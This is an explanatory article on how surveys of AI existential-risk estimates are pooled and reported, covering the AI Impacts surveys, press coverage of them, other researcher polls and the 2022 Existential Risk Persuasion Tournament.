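# Reporting disagreement instead of a single AI risk number

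## How one pooled number hides a divided panel

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or a comparable catastrophe such as a permanent loss of human control over the future. Nothing of the kind has ever happened, so estimates of its probability rest on people's judgment rather than on counts of past cases. Survey organisers ask AI researchers, forecasters or members of the public for a percentage, then combine the answers. People in the field call one person's answer a p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

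Experts' estimates of existential risk from AI differ widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, starts with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who estimates a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, a founder of modern machine learning who believes the chance is effectively zero. Readers outside the field mostly see a single figure, often the 5% median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Such a figure is an aggregate, or pooled figure, computed from many people's estimates. The result depends on the pooling method as well as the estimates, and each method discards different information.

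### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The mean of a panel's answers depends heavily on the high ones and hardly reflects differences among the low ones. If one member of a panel of a hundred moves from 1% to 91%, the mean rises by 0.9 percentage points. If the same person instead moves from 1% to one in a million, the mean falls by only 0.01 points, even though their estimate is now 10,000 times lower.

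The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The most worried member of a panel can go from 30% to 99% without changing it, which is useful when a few people have misread the question or want to make a point. But the median doesn't show how far away the other answers are. When the number of answers is even, the usual convention is to average the two middle ones, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does when combining forecasts from several language models.

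The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To pool a panel's answers with the geometric mean of odds, one turns each probability into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the root (the square root for two people, the tenth root for ten) and turns the result back into a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or "log-odds", gives the same answer, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this perhaps the most natural way to think of the method. Because the method multiplies, it reflects the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which barely affects the arithmetic mean. It also lets low answers strongly affect the result. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which compares ways of pooling forecasts from language models,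 notes this sensitivity to probabilities near zero. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled probability zero, whatever everybody else thinks.

These methods rest on different assumptions about what the answers represent. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026), averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternative accounts applies but it is unclear which. The geometric method is exact in other cases, such as when both reports repeat the same evidence. For two reports of 30% and 80%, the choice hardly matters, since the mean is 55% and the geometric mean of odds gives 57%. It matters a lot when some of the answers are very small, as many answers about AI catastrophe are.

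### A panel of ten

Suppose ten forecasters estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and five say 0.1% while five say 20%. The mean is 10.05%. The median is also 10.05%, because it is the average of the two middle answers, 0.1% and 20%. The two estimates correspond to odds of about 0.001 and 0.25. Because the panel is evenly split, the geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product, about 0.0158, which is a probability of roughly 1.6%.

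Nobody on the panel gave any of these three figures. The five low forecasters think 10.05% is about a hundred times too high, and the five high forecasters think it is about half of what it should be. The matching mean and median can also mislead, because a reader who knows that the two often differ in lopsided data may take the match as a sign that the panel is not divided. Ten people who all answered 10.05% would produce the same mean and median. A reader who sees the 1.6% next to the other two figures can at least tell that something is odd, but on its own it looks like the view of a moderately relaxed panel. Its odds are about sixteen times those of the low group and one sixteenth of those of the high group, so it is the midpoint between them in ratio terms.

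Statisticians call such a set of answers polarized, or bimodal, because the answers cluster in two separate places with few in between. Real AI experts seem to be divided in a similar way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the expert survey above as finding two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low probabilities, and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones.

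A common remedy is to print the interquartile range beside the median. This range runs from the answer a quarter of the way up the ordered list to the answer three quarters of the way up, which for the panel of ten is 0.1% to 20%. Printing it is an improvement because it shows that the answers lie far apart, but it does not show that the panel is split. In another panel of ten, three people might say 0.1%, three might say 20%, and the other four might say 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%. The interquartile range would be the same, the median would be 10% and the mean 10.03%, but four of its ten members would hold intermediate views, and a compromise figure near 10% would have some supporters.

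Pooling sometimes preserves the split. *Decentralized Aggregation* describes averaging as a method that "tends to preserve disagreement among forecasters", and for some questions this is right. If half of a panel is sure that an event will happen around 2030 and the other half is sure it will happen around 2100, the average of their forecasts is a curve with two peaks. But on a yes-or-no question, each forecast is a single number and so is the average, which therefore can't show the split.

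### The eleventh forecaster

If the organisers invite an eleventh person, the median becomes the sixth of the ordered answers, which is 0.1% if the newcomer says 0.1% and 20% if the newcomer says 20%. The mean moves by about 0.9 percentage points in either case.

| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people who all say 10.05% | 10.05% | 10.05% | 10.05% |
| Five at 0.1%, five at 20% | 10.05% | 10.05% | 1.6% |
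| Six at 0.1%, five at 20% | 9.15% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Five at 0.1%, six at 20% | 10.95% | 20% | 2.0% |

When a panel is evenly split between 0.1% and 20%, one new member who joins either camp decides which of the two becomes the median, and they differ by a factor of two hundred. Textbooks recommend the median because extreme answers do not disturb it. That advice is sound when most answers are near the middle, because an extra person then moves the median only to a nearby answer. In a polarized panel, the next answer is on the other side of the gap. The median then depends only on which camp is larger, so it is 0.1% whether the low camp has six members out of eleven or all eleven.

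A larger panel does not fix this. In a panel of 1,001 with the same two opinions, a split of 501 to 500 decides the median just as six to five does. Only the proportion of the two camps matters, and that depends on whom the organisers approached and who agreed to take part. AI risk has no neutral list of experts to draw from. Machine-learning researchers, people who work on AI safety and professional forecasters all have some claim to be the relevant experts, and their opinions differ systematically. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Adding ten machine-learning researchers without that background will probably lower the median, and adding ten safety researchers will probably raise it, without anybody having changed their mind.

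*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard University, using a question that the organisers adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60% and its mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers. The organisers attribute the difference partly to self-selection, which is surely right, because people who expect no danger from AI are less likely to attend a talk about it. But they also reworded the question slightly, offered ranges to tick where the researchers had typed a number, and asked more than two years later. We can't tell from the two medians how much of the gap each of these factors explains.

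### Disagreement, uncertainty and the wording of the question

A report may give a figure of 10%, rather than 0% or 100%, for several unrelated reasons. The forecasters may disagree with each other, each may be individually unsure, or they may have answered different questions.

Disagreement is the spread between different people's estimates, while individual uncertainty is the spread within one person's own forecast, which can be wide even when everyone agrees. Suppose ten people all give 2060 as their best guess for some milestone in AI, and each adds that 2035 or 2150 would not surprise them. That panel has no disagreement but a great deal of uncertainty. If another ten split evenly between 2035 and 2085, each confident to within a couple of years, their average best guess is also 2060. For a quantity like a date, the variance of the pooled forecast is the average individual variance plus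 the variance between people, as *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) sets out for economic surveys. The distinction is harder to see with a yes-or-no question, because a bare "20%" does not show whether the forecaster would stick to it when challenged or would have been nearly as happy with 5%. Organisers who want to know need to ask for a range as well.

Disagreement is easy to compute, but it is an unreliable measure of uncertainty because the two can move in opposite directions. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) presents an economic model of people who observe a changing situation at different times. As their information gets older, their forecasts all move towards the same long-run average, so they agree more while each of them knows less. A panel on AI risk could agree for the same reason, with most members giving the same conventional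 figure because they have nothing better to go on.

A confidence interval around a median can also hide disagreement. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute presented the results of a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the probability of human extinction. One commenter thought the 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk seemed quite narrow, with upper bounds only two to five times the lower ones. Another replied that the intervals concern each group's median forecast, not any forecaster's own uncertainty, and that their width depends on how closely the answers cluster around the median, not on the tails. Suppose that 450 people say 0.1% and 550 say 20%. The median is 20%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 20%, since any similar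 sample would almost certainly have the same majority. The interval gives no sign that 450 people think the risk is two hundred times smaller.

Finally, people with the same beliefs may give different numbers because they understood the question differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts who state a p(doom) give no time limit, and that "doom" can refer to human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. Suppose two people both think that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction this century and a 10% chance of permanently disempowering humanity at some point. If one answers 2% and the other 10%, they appear to disagree fivefold even though their beliefs are the same. Two people can also appear to agree when one gives a figure for extinction and the other gives the same figure for disempowerment. No pooling method can correct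 for this afterwards. It helps to include a date and a definition in the question, and to ask respondents how they interpreted it.

### Small probabilities in factors of ten

Estimates of 0.1% and 1% differ by 0.9 percentage points, as do estimates of 20% and 20.9%. Hardly anyone would call the second pair a disagreement. The first pair is the difference between an event happening once in a thousand such cases and ten times in a thousand. For most purposes, such as setting insurance premiums or deciding how much to spend on prevention, that tenfold ratio matters more than the 0.9-point gap. Subtraction makes all small probabilities look alike, so researchers compare them by ratio, usually in factors of ten, or orders of magnitude.

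*The Improbability Scale* measures this by writing the probability as a power of ten and taking the exponent without its minus sign. Certainty scores 0, 10% scores 1 and 1% scores 2. Rolling a seven with a pair of dice scores 0.8, being struck by lightning in a given year 5.4, and drawing a royal flush in a five-card deal 5.8. On the panel of ten, the high group's 20% scores 0.7, close to rolling a seven, and the low group's 0.1% scores 3, so the groups are 2.3 factors of ten apart.

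The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about where two groups disagree more. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discusses the results of the 2022 tournament. Experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, they gave 20% and 9%. The gap in percentage points is larger for catastrophe (11 points against 5), but the ratio is larger for extinction (six against about two). Karger uses ratios, and he describes the gap between estimates of 25% and 0.1% as a 250-fold difference.

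Ratios also have a weakness, because they treat every digit after the decimal point as meaningful. Forecasts of 0.001% and 0.00001% differ by a factor of 100, but it is quite possible that both forecasters meant only "very unlikely". Karger says in the same interview that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. The notation may matter too. One commenter on the Institute's announcement observed that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low and a one-in-a-thousand chance feels high, though they are the same number.

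The scale also affects whether a panel looks polarized. For example, a large group's log-odds might follow a bell curve centred on even odds, with a standard deviation of 5. The curve has one peak, but sorting the same answers into bins of 0–10%, 10–50%, 50–90% and 90–100% puts about a third of the group in each outer bin and a sixth in each inner one, so a bar chart shows two peaks. This happens because the outer bins cover every probability below 10% or above 90%, which is where most of a curve this wide lies. The panel of ten, by contrast, has a gap on either scale, because no one's answer falls between 0.1% and 20%.

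## The AI Impacts surveys and the claim that half of researchers see a 10% risk

The often-quoted median of 5% comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The more alarming claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction also goes back to these surveys. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and kept the questions almost identical so that she could compare the rounds.

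### Who answered

In 2016 and 2022, Grace and her colleagues invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, about 17% of those invited, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (Grace, October 2025). The next round took place in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). For that round, the team added four venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR) and wrote to everyone whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. It paid respondents around $50 each, and 2,778 people, or 15%, took part.

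AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 round in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a 10% response rate. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered before any of the AI models of 2025 and 2026 came out. The survey team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the team took the addresses.

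### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, nearly every respondent answered two questions about catastrophe. One concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines will exist one day and divided a probability of 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

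The other question had three wordings, assigned to respondents at random. All three had the form "What probability do you put on" some cause "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general wording, the cause was "future AI advances". In the control wording, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The century wording was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added. AI Impacts had used the general and control wordings in 2022 and added the century wording in 2023.

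| Round | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Long-run effect "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | General wording | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under 50% |
| 2022 | Control wording | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least 50% |
| 2023 | Long-run effect "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| 2023 | General wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
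| 2023 | Control wording | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 2023 | Century wording | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |
| 2024 | General wording | – | 10% | 18.3% | at least 50% |
| 2024 | All three wordings together | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

Some of the shares in the last column are limits inferred from the median. If the median is 10%, at least half of the answers are 10% or more, and if it is 5%, fewer than half are. The highest share in 2023, 51.4%, must have come from the control wording, since only that wording had a median of 10%. The 2016 survey asked only the long-run question, which also had a median of 5%.

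The control wording should not have the highest figures. Any catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI is also one caused by AI advances, so the control wording can't logically have a higher probability than the general one. In both rounds, however, the people who saw the control wording gave higher answers. The two wordings went to different, randomly assigned groups, which should hold much the same views. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, more than chance would normally produce in groups of this size. Naming a specific mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine.

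In 2023, respondents to the long-run question gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of only 9.0%, against 14.4% to 19.4% for the three wordings about extinction, although almost the same people answered both questions. One would expect the long-run answers to be higher, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment and respondents took the arrival of very capable machines for granted. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have reminded them how many other things could happen. Answers depended a good deal on the form of the question, and no one knows which form comes closest to what respondents believe.

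These effects are small next to the differences between respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the 2023 interquartile ranges as widths of 19 points for the general wording, 29 for the control wording and 19.9 for the century wording. Those widths are consistent with quartiles of 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20%. So on the general wording, about a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and about a quarter said 20% or more. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the same 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%.

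Many respondents disagreed with their colleagues and were also unsure themselves. On the long-run question, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. More than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

### Round numbers and the jump from 5% to 10%

Between 2023 and 2024, the median for the general wording doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median moved more because nearly everyone answers such questions with one of a few round numbers, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, so the median can only jump from one of these to the next.

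Suppose 101 researchers answer. Thirty say 1% or less, 23 say 5%, 20 say 10% and 28 say more than 10%. The median is the 51st answer from lowest to highest, which is 5%. If three of the people at 5% change their answer to 10%, the median doubles to 10%. The mean rises by only 0.15 percentage points, and the share giving at least 10% goes from 47.5% to 50.5%. As with the panel of ten and its eleventh member, a few people can move the median a long way.

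Something similar probably happened in the real survey. The 2023 shares imply that between 44% and 48% of respondents, across the three wordings together, gave 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did. That shift of three to seven points was enough to move the median from one cluster of answers to the next. Some of the shift may not reflect a change of opinion, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10% and the two groups of respondents may differ in other ways. The median did double, but a headline saying that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled would badly mislead readers about how much researchers' views had changed.

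Heaping can also hide a change in the answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the long-run question fell from 14% to 9.0%, and the share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5% because the middle answer was still among the many answers of exactly 5%. The 2023 survey also covered six venues instead of two, so it is again unclear how much opinion had moved.

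Because many answers are probably exactly 10%, "10% or more" and "more than 10%" can cover very different numbers of people. In the example above, once the three have changed their minds, 51 people give 10% or more and only 28 give more than 10%. AI Impacts has not always distinguished between the two. *Thousands of AI Authors* states in its text that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, but the chart beside it counts everyone at 10% or higher. A January 2024 social media post by AI Impacts, which DailyAI reproduced, likewise put the share who "give over 10%" at about a third to a half.

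### From survey answers to headlines

The claim about half of AI researchers reached a wide audience in March 2023. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, said in a talk called *The AI Dilemma* that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humanity would go extinct because of its inability to control AI. Later that month, in a New York Times essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, they made a similar claim about half of a group of more than 700 researchers.

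The talk's wording suggests that the claim comes from the control question in the 2022 survey. Only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents answered that question, and their median answer of 10% means that at least 81 of them gave 10% or more. Grace has a good reply to critics of this small number. Writing for AI Impacts, she explains that the team shows most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that it can ask more questions without making the survey longer. People who looked at the number of answers wrongly concluded that most respondents had skipped the question. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. A random 162 people can represent all 738 respondents, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

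The talk's choice of question is harder to defend, because it used the wording with the highest answers. In 2022, fewer than half of the 149 people who saw the general wording gave 10% or more. Of those who answered the long-run question, 48% did. "Nearly half of the respondents" would have been fair. The talk also presented the respondents, about a sixth of the invited authors at two conferences, as AI researchers in general. The results for December 2024 fit the claim better, since 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three wordings gave 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more. Even so, nine out of ten researchers did not reply, so the 51% describes only those who did.

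When AI Impacts published the 2023 round in January 2024, journalists reported the 5% figure instead. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributes this view to "over 1,500 different artificial intelligence researchers". That count probably comes from the 57.8% of respondents, about 1,560 people, who gave *at least* 5% to an extremely bad outcome on the long-run question. A copy of the New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* likewise reports that 58% of the scientists believe in "a 5% chance", and Breezy Scroll puts the share who believe in a 5% risk at almost 58%.

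About two thirds of the 58% whom these articles credit with a 5% estimate put the risk at 10% or above. On the same question, 37.8% of all respondents gave 10% or more, including one in ten who gave 25% or more, and only 20% gave between 5% and 10%. The other 42% gave less than 5%. The articles reported agreement on a number that perhaps a fifth of respondents chose. TIME (2024) correctly wrote of a majority who saw "an at least 5% chance".

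IT Brew (2024) made a different mistake, reporting the median as "an average estimate of 5%". Most people take an average to be the mean, which was 9.0% on the long-run question and 14.4% to 19.4% on the others, or roughly two to four times the reported figure. The mistake is easy to make because the mean and median are nearly the same for many familiar quantities, such as people's heights.

Most of these articles also left out disempowerment, which all three wordings include. BroBible wrote only of human extinction, as did *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an academic text that gives the result of the century wording as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk". The journalists could cite AI Impacts itself in their defence, because the caption of the main results table in *Thousands of AI Authors* describes the figures as estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. The heading of that section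 also refers to extinction.

The omission may matter a great deal, because a researcher who answered 10% may put the chance of extinction itself at only 1%. Grace lists this omission among the survey's real weaknesses and says it is unclear how much of their probability respondents place on literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, because several respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

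Grace told New Scientist, in a remark the New York Post repeated, that it was "an important signal" that most AI researchers do not find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity. She thought this general belief in a risk that is not minuscule was more telling than any exact percentage. Her reading fits the data much better than the headlines do. It depends on how many researchers give more than a negligible probability, so it does not need the pooled figure.

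In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models the survey question in its general wording. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments. He thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, further shaped by how developers train the models, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that humans do not have. Someone who asks a chatbot for the probability will probably get one moderate number without learning that a quarter of the researchers said about 1% or less.

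### Criticisms and Grace's replies

Critics of the survey have mostly objected to its questions, response rate and funding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part because many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who worry about existential risk. If many other researchers declined for the same reason, the results overstate concern.

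Grace's main answer is that few people could have known the survey would ask about risk. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. Recipients could look at the first three pages without answering, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and many of them probably left before the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In 2022 she also tested different logos and affiliations, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI, and found no consistent effect on the response rate.

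She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to reply than others, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Among people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and gave higher medians. Women were also less likely to reply, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

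She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. So 15% is respectable for a survey of this size, but it doesn't show what the other 85% think. The check on people who had thought little about the subject is better evidence, because it removes the respondents with the most obvious motive for taking part. It can't remove a bias shared by the whole group, such as a tendency for people who find the future of AI interesting to answer surveys about it.

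Grace also worked out a worst case, in which the least worried 5% of respondents dropped out before the end and another 5% of the least worried skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be what now looks like the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. Her calculation is correct, and it supports the statement that the median was 5%, because everyone from the 45th percentile to the 50th gave the same answer. The claim that half of researchers see at least a 10% risk is the more dramatic of the series' two most quoted results, but it is less robust. If the least worried 5% had dropped out of the 2024 round, the true share who put the risk at 10% or more would be about 48% instead of 51%.

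Critics object that the team may have slanted the survey to please donors who worry about AI risk. Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to paying respondents, which reduces the bias that the critics suspect. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. Readers have only her word that funding was easy to find, but the team has published the questions, so anyone can check them for a slant.

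Another criticism is that people who say "5%" may mean something far smaller. *Thousands of AI Authors* mentions a 2023 experiment in which college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that somebody who believes the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that the many answers of 10% and 50% can hardly be attempts to express a tiny number, and that the researchers who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. She accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. That would not change the median and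 would hardly change the mean, but it would greatly widen the disagreement as measured in factors of ten.

Grace also concedes that framing affected more than the extinction answers. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they didn't expect the automation of every occupation to be that likely until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and says people should treat them as rough estimates. She still thinks they are worth having, because policymakers bet on guesses about the future anyway, and because people often used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried. The survey refutes that assumption even if its forecasts are inaccurate, because many researchers put the risk well above zero under every wording.

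### What researchers worry about most

In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them, without offering a list or asking for probabilities. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) was the first paper to describe the survey. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report more than 4,000 respondents, which they think makes it the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a member of the team quotes the question as "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% of respondents named existential risk, although a larger group mentioned problems of control or alignment, that is, of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

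The 51% and the 3% can both be right because the surveys counted different things. AI Impacts counted everyone who gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, while the London team counted only those who named it as their main worry. As Portfolio points out, a researcher can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. AI Impacts' 2024 results show the same order of concerns. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. All these percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, but a reader who sees "3%" and "existential risk" in one sentence could easily take the 3% for a probability.

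Still, the combination is strange, because someone who believed there was a 10% chance of losing humanity's future would presumably worry about that more than about deepfakes. Perhaps some respondents give 10% as a polite way of saying "I can't rule it out" and would not act on it. Others may reserve worry for the near future, or for problems they can do something about. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right, because nobody has put both questions to the same people and then asked them to explain their answers.

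The London survey has its own weaknesses. Grace points out that 4% of the people invited took part, against 15% in her 2023 survey, that its authors did not make clear how they chose whom to invite, and that they excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. She is not a neutral judge, but a response rate of 4% leaves more room for bias, in either direction, than one of 15%. The London survey's authors object to asking for probabilities at all. They concluded, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, that the range of views among researchers is "currently drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

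A third survey reached the press in November 2026, when *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This was probably a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, conducted between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on that poll, 39.2% wanted to slow development and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, for a total of 54.9%, while 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

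With about a hundred respondents, the margin of error on 54.9% is nearly ten points either way, even if the respondents were a random sample of all AI researchers. So the poll does not establish that a majority of the field wants to slow down. In the much larger AI Impacts round of December 2024, 34% said they would feel most optimistic with slower progress, 34% with faster progress and 29% with the current speed. Opinion may well have moved in the two years between the surveys, but the questions also differed. AI Impacts asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic, while Cybernews asked what developers should do.

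Cybernews asked how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself would become a major risk to humanity within five years, not how likely extinction was. Of the respondents, 30.4% said very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. An editor could accurately report either that nearly two thirds of researchers find the scenario plausible or that fewer than a third find it very plausible.

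## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid experts and superforecasters to estimate how likely various global disasters were and to defend their estimates to one another. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had not been asked to defend theirs. The Institute hoped that months of debate would bring the estimates closer together, but they hardly moved. It published a separate median for each group, which is more informative than one pooled figure but still hides most of the disagreement.

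### How the tournament worked

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. The organisers advertised for them in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked for people who had studied existential risk, "formally or informally", and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements.

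Over four stages, participants forecast first alone and then in teams, writing out their reasons, reading their teammates' and revising their forecasts. The questions ranged from events in the next three years to human extinction by 2100. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the tournament did not count permanent disempowerment, so its figures for AI should be lower than the surveys' even if everyone held the same beliefs.

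It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that won't be settled until 2100, or on human extinction, which would leave nobody to pay. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly. The organisers instead gave prizes for good written reasons and, for dates after 2030, used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what the experts and the superforecasters will answer, and the closest predictions score best. A participant who believes the risk is 30% can say so and still earn a high score by correctly predicting that most others will say 1%. The score measures how well participants understand each other's opinions, which may or may not correlate with accuracy about 2100.

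According to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the tournament brought together experts who knew the subject and superforecasters who knew how to turn evidence into probabilities, in the hope that they would converge on good predictions.

### A median for each group

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
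| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

In the first two rows, "experts" means the specialists from every field. In the last three, it means only the AI experts.

The AI experts' median for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio rises to 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030, but the gap in percentage points shrinks, from 2.6 for 2100 to 1.1 for 2050 and 0.02 for 2030.

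The choice of scale also affects how unusual the dispute over AI looks. According to the Institute, the two groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. But one commenter on its announcement listed the median estimates for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 as 0.074% for superforecasters and 0.55% for the nuclear experts. The ratio between them is 7.4, nearly the same as for AI.

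In the teams' written reasons, people with low estimates argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard, since millions live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also pointed to earlier predictions of human-level AI that had failed. People with high estimates cited the speed of recent progress, pathogens that an AI might design or release, and the temptation to give AI control of critical systems because it would run them more efficiently.

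The two sides disagreed less about whether human-level AI would arrive. Alexander notes that most participants in both groups expected it by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to forecast extinction by 2100 again, this time assuming that human-level AI would exist by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Most of the disagreement therefore remained when both groups assumed the same technology, so it must concern what such AI would do, or what people would do about it.

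The groups also agreed on where extra resources should go, which the medians of 0.38% and 3% do not show. When the organisers asked how to divide a further $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the survey after the tournament, when asked to allocate $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks.

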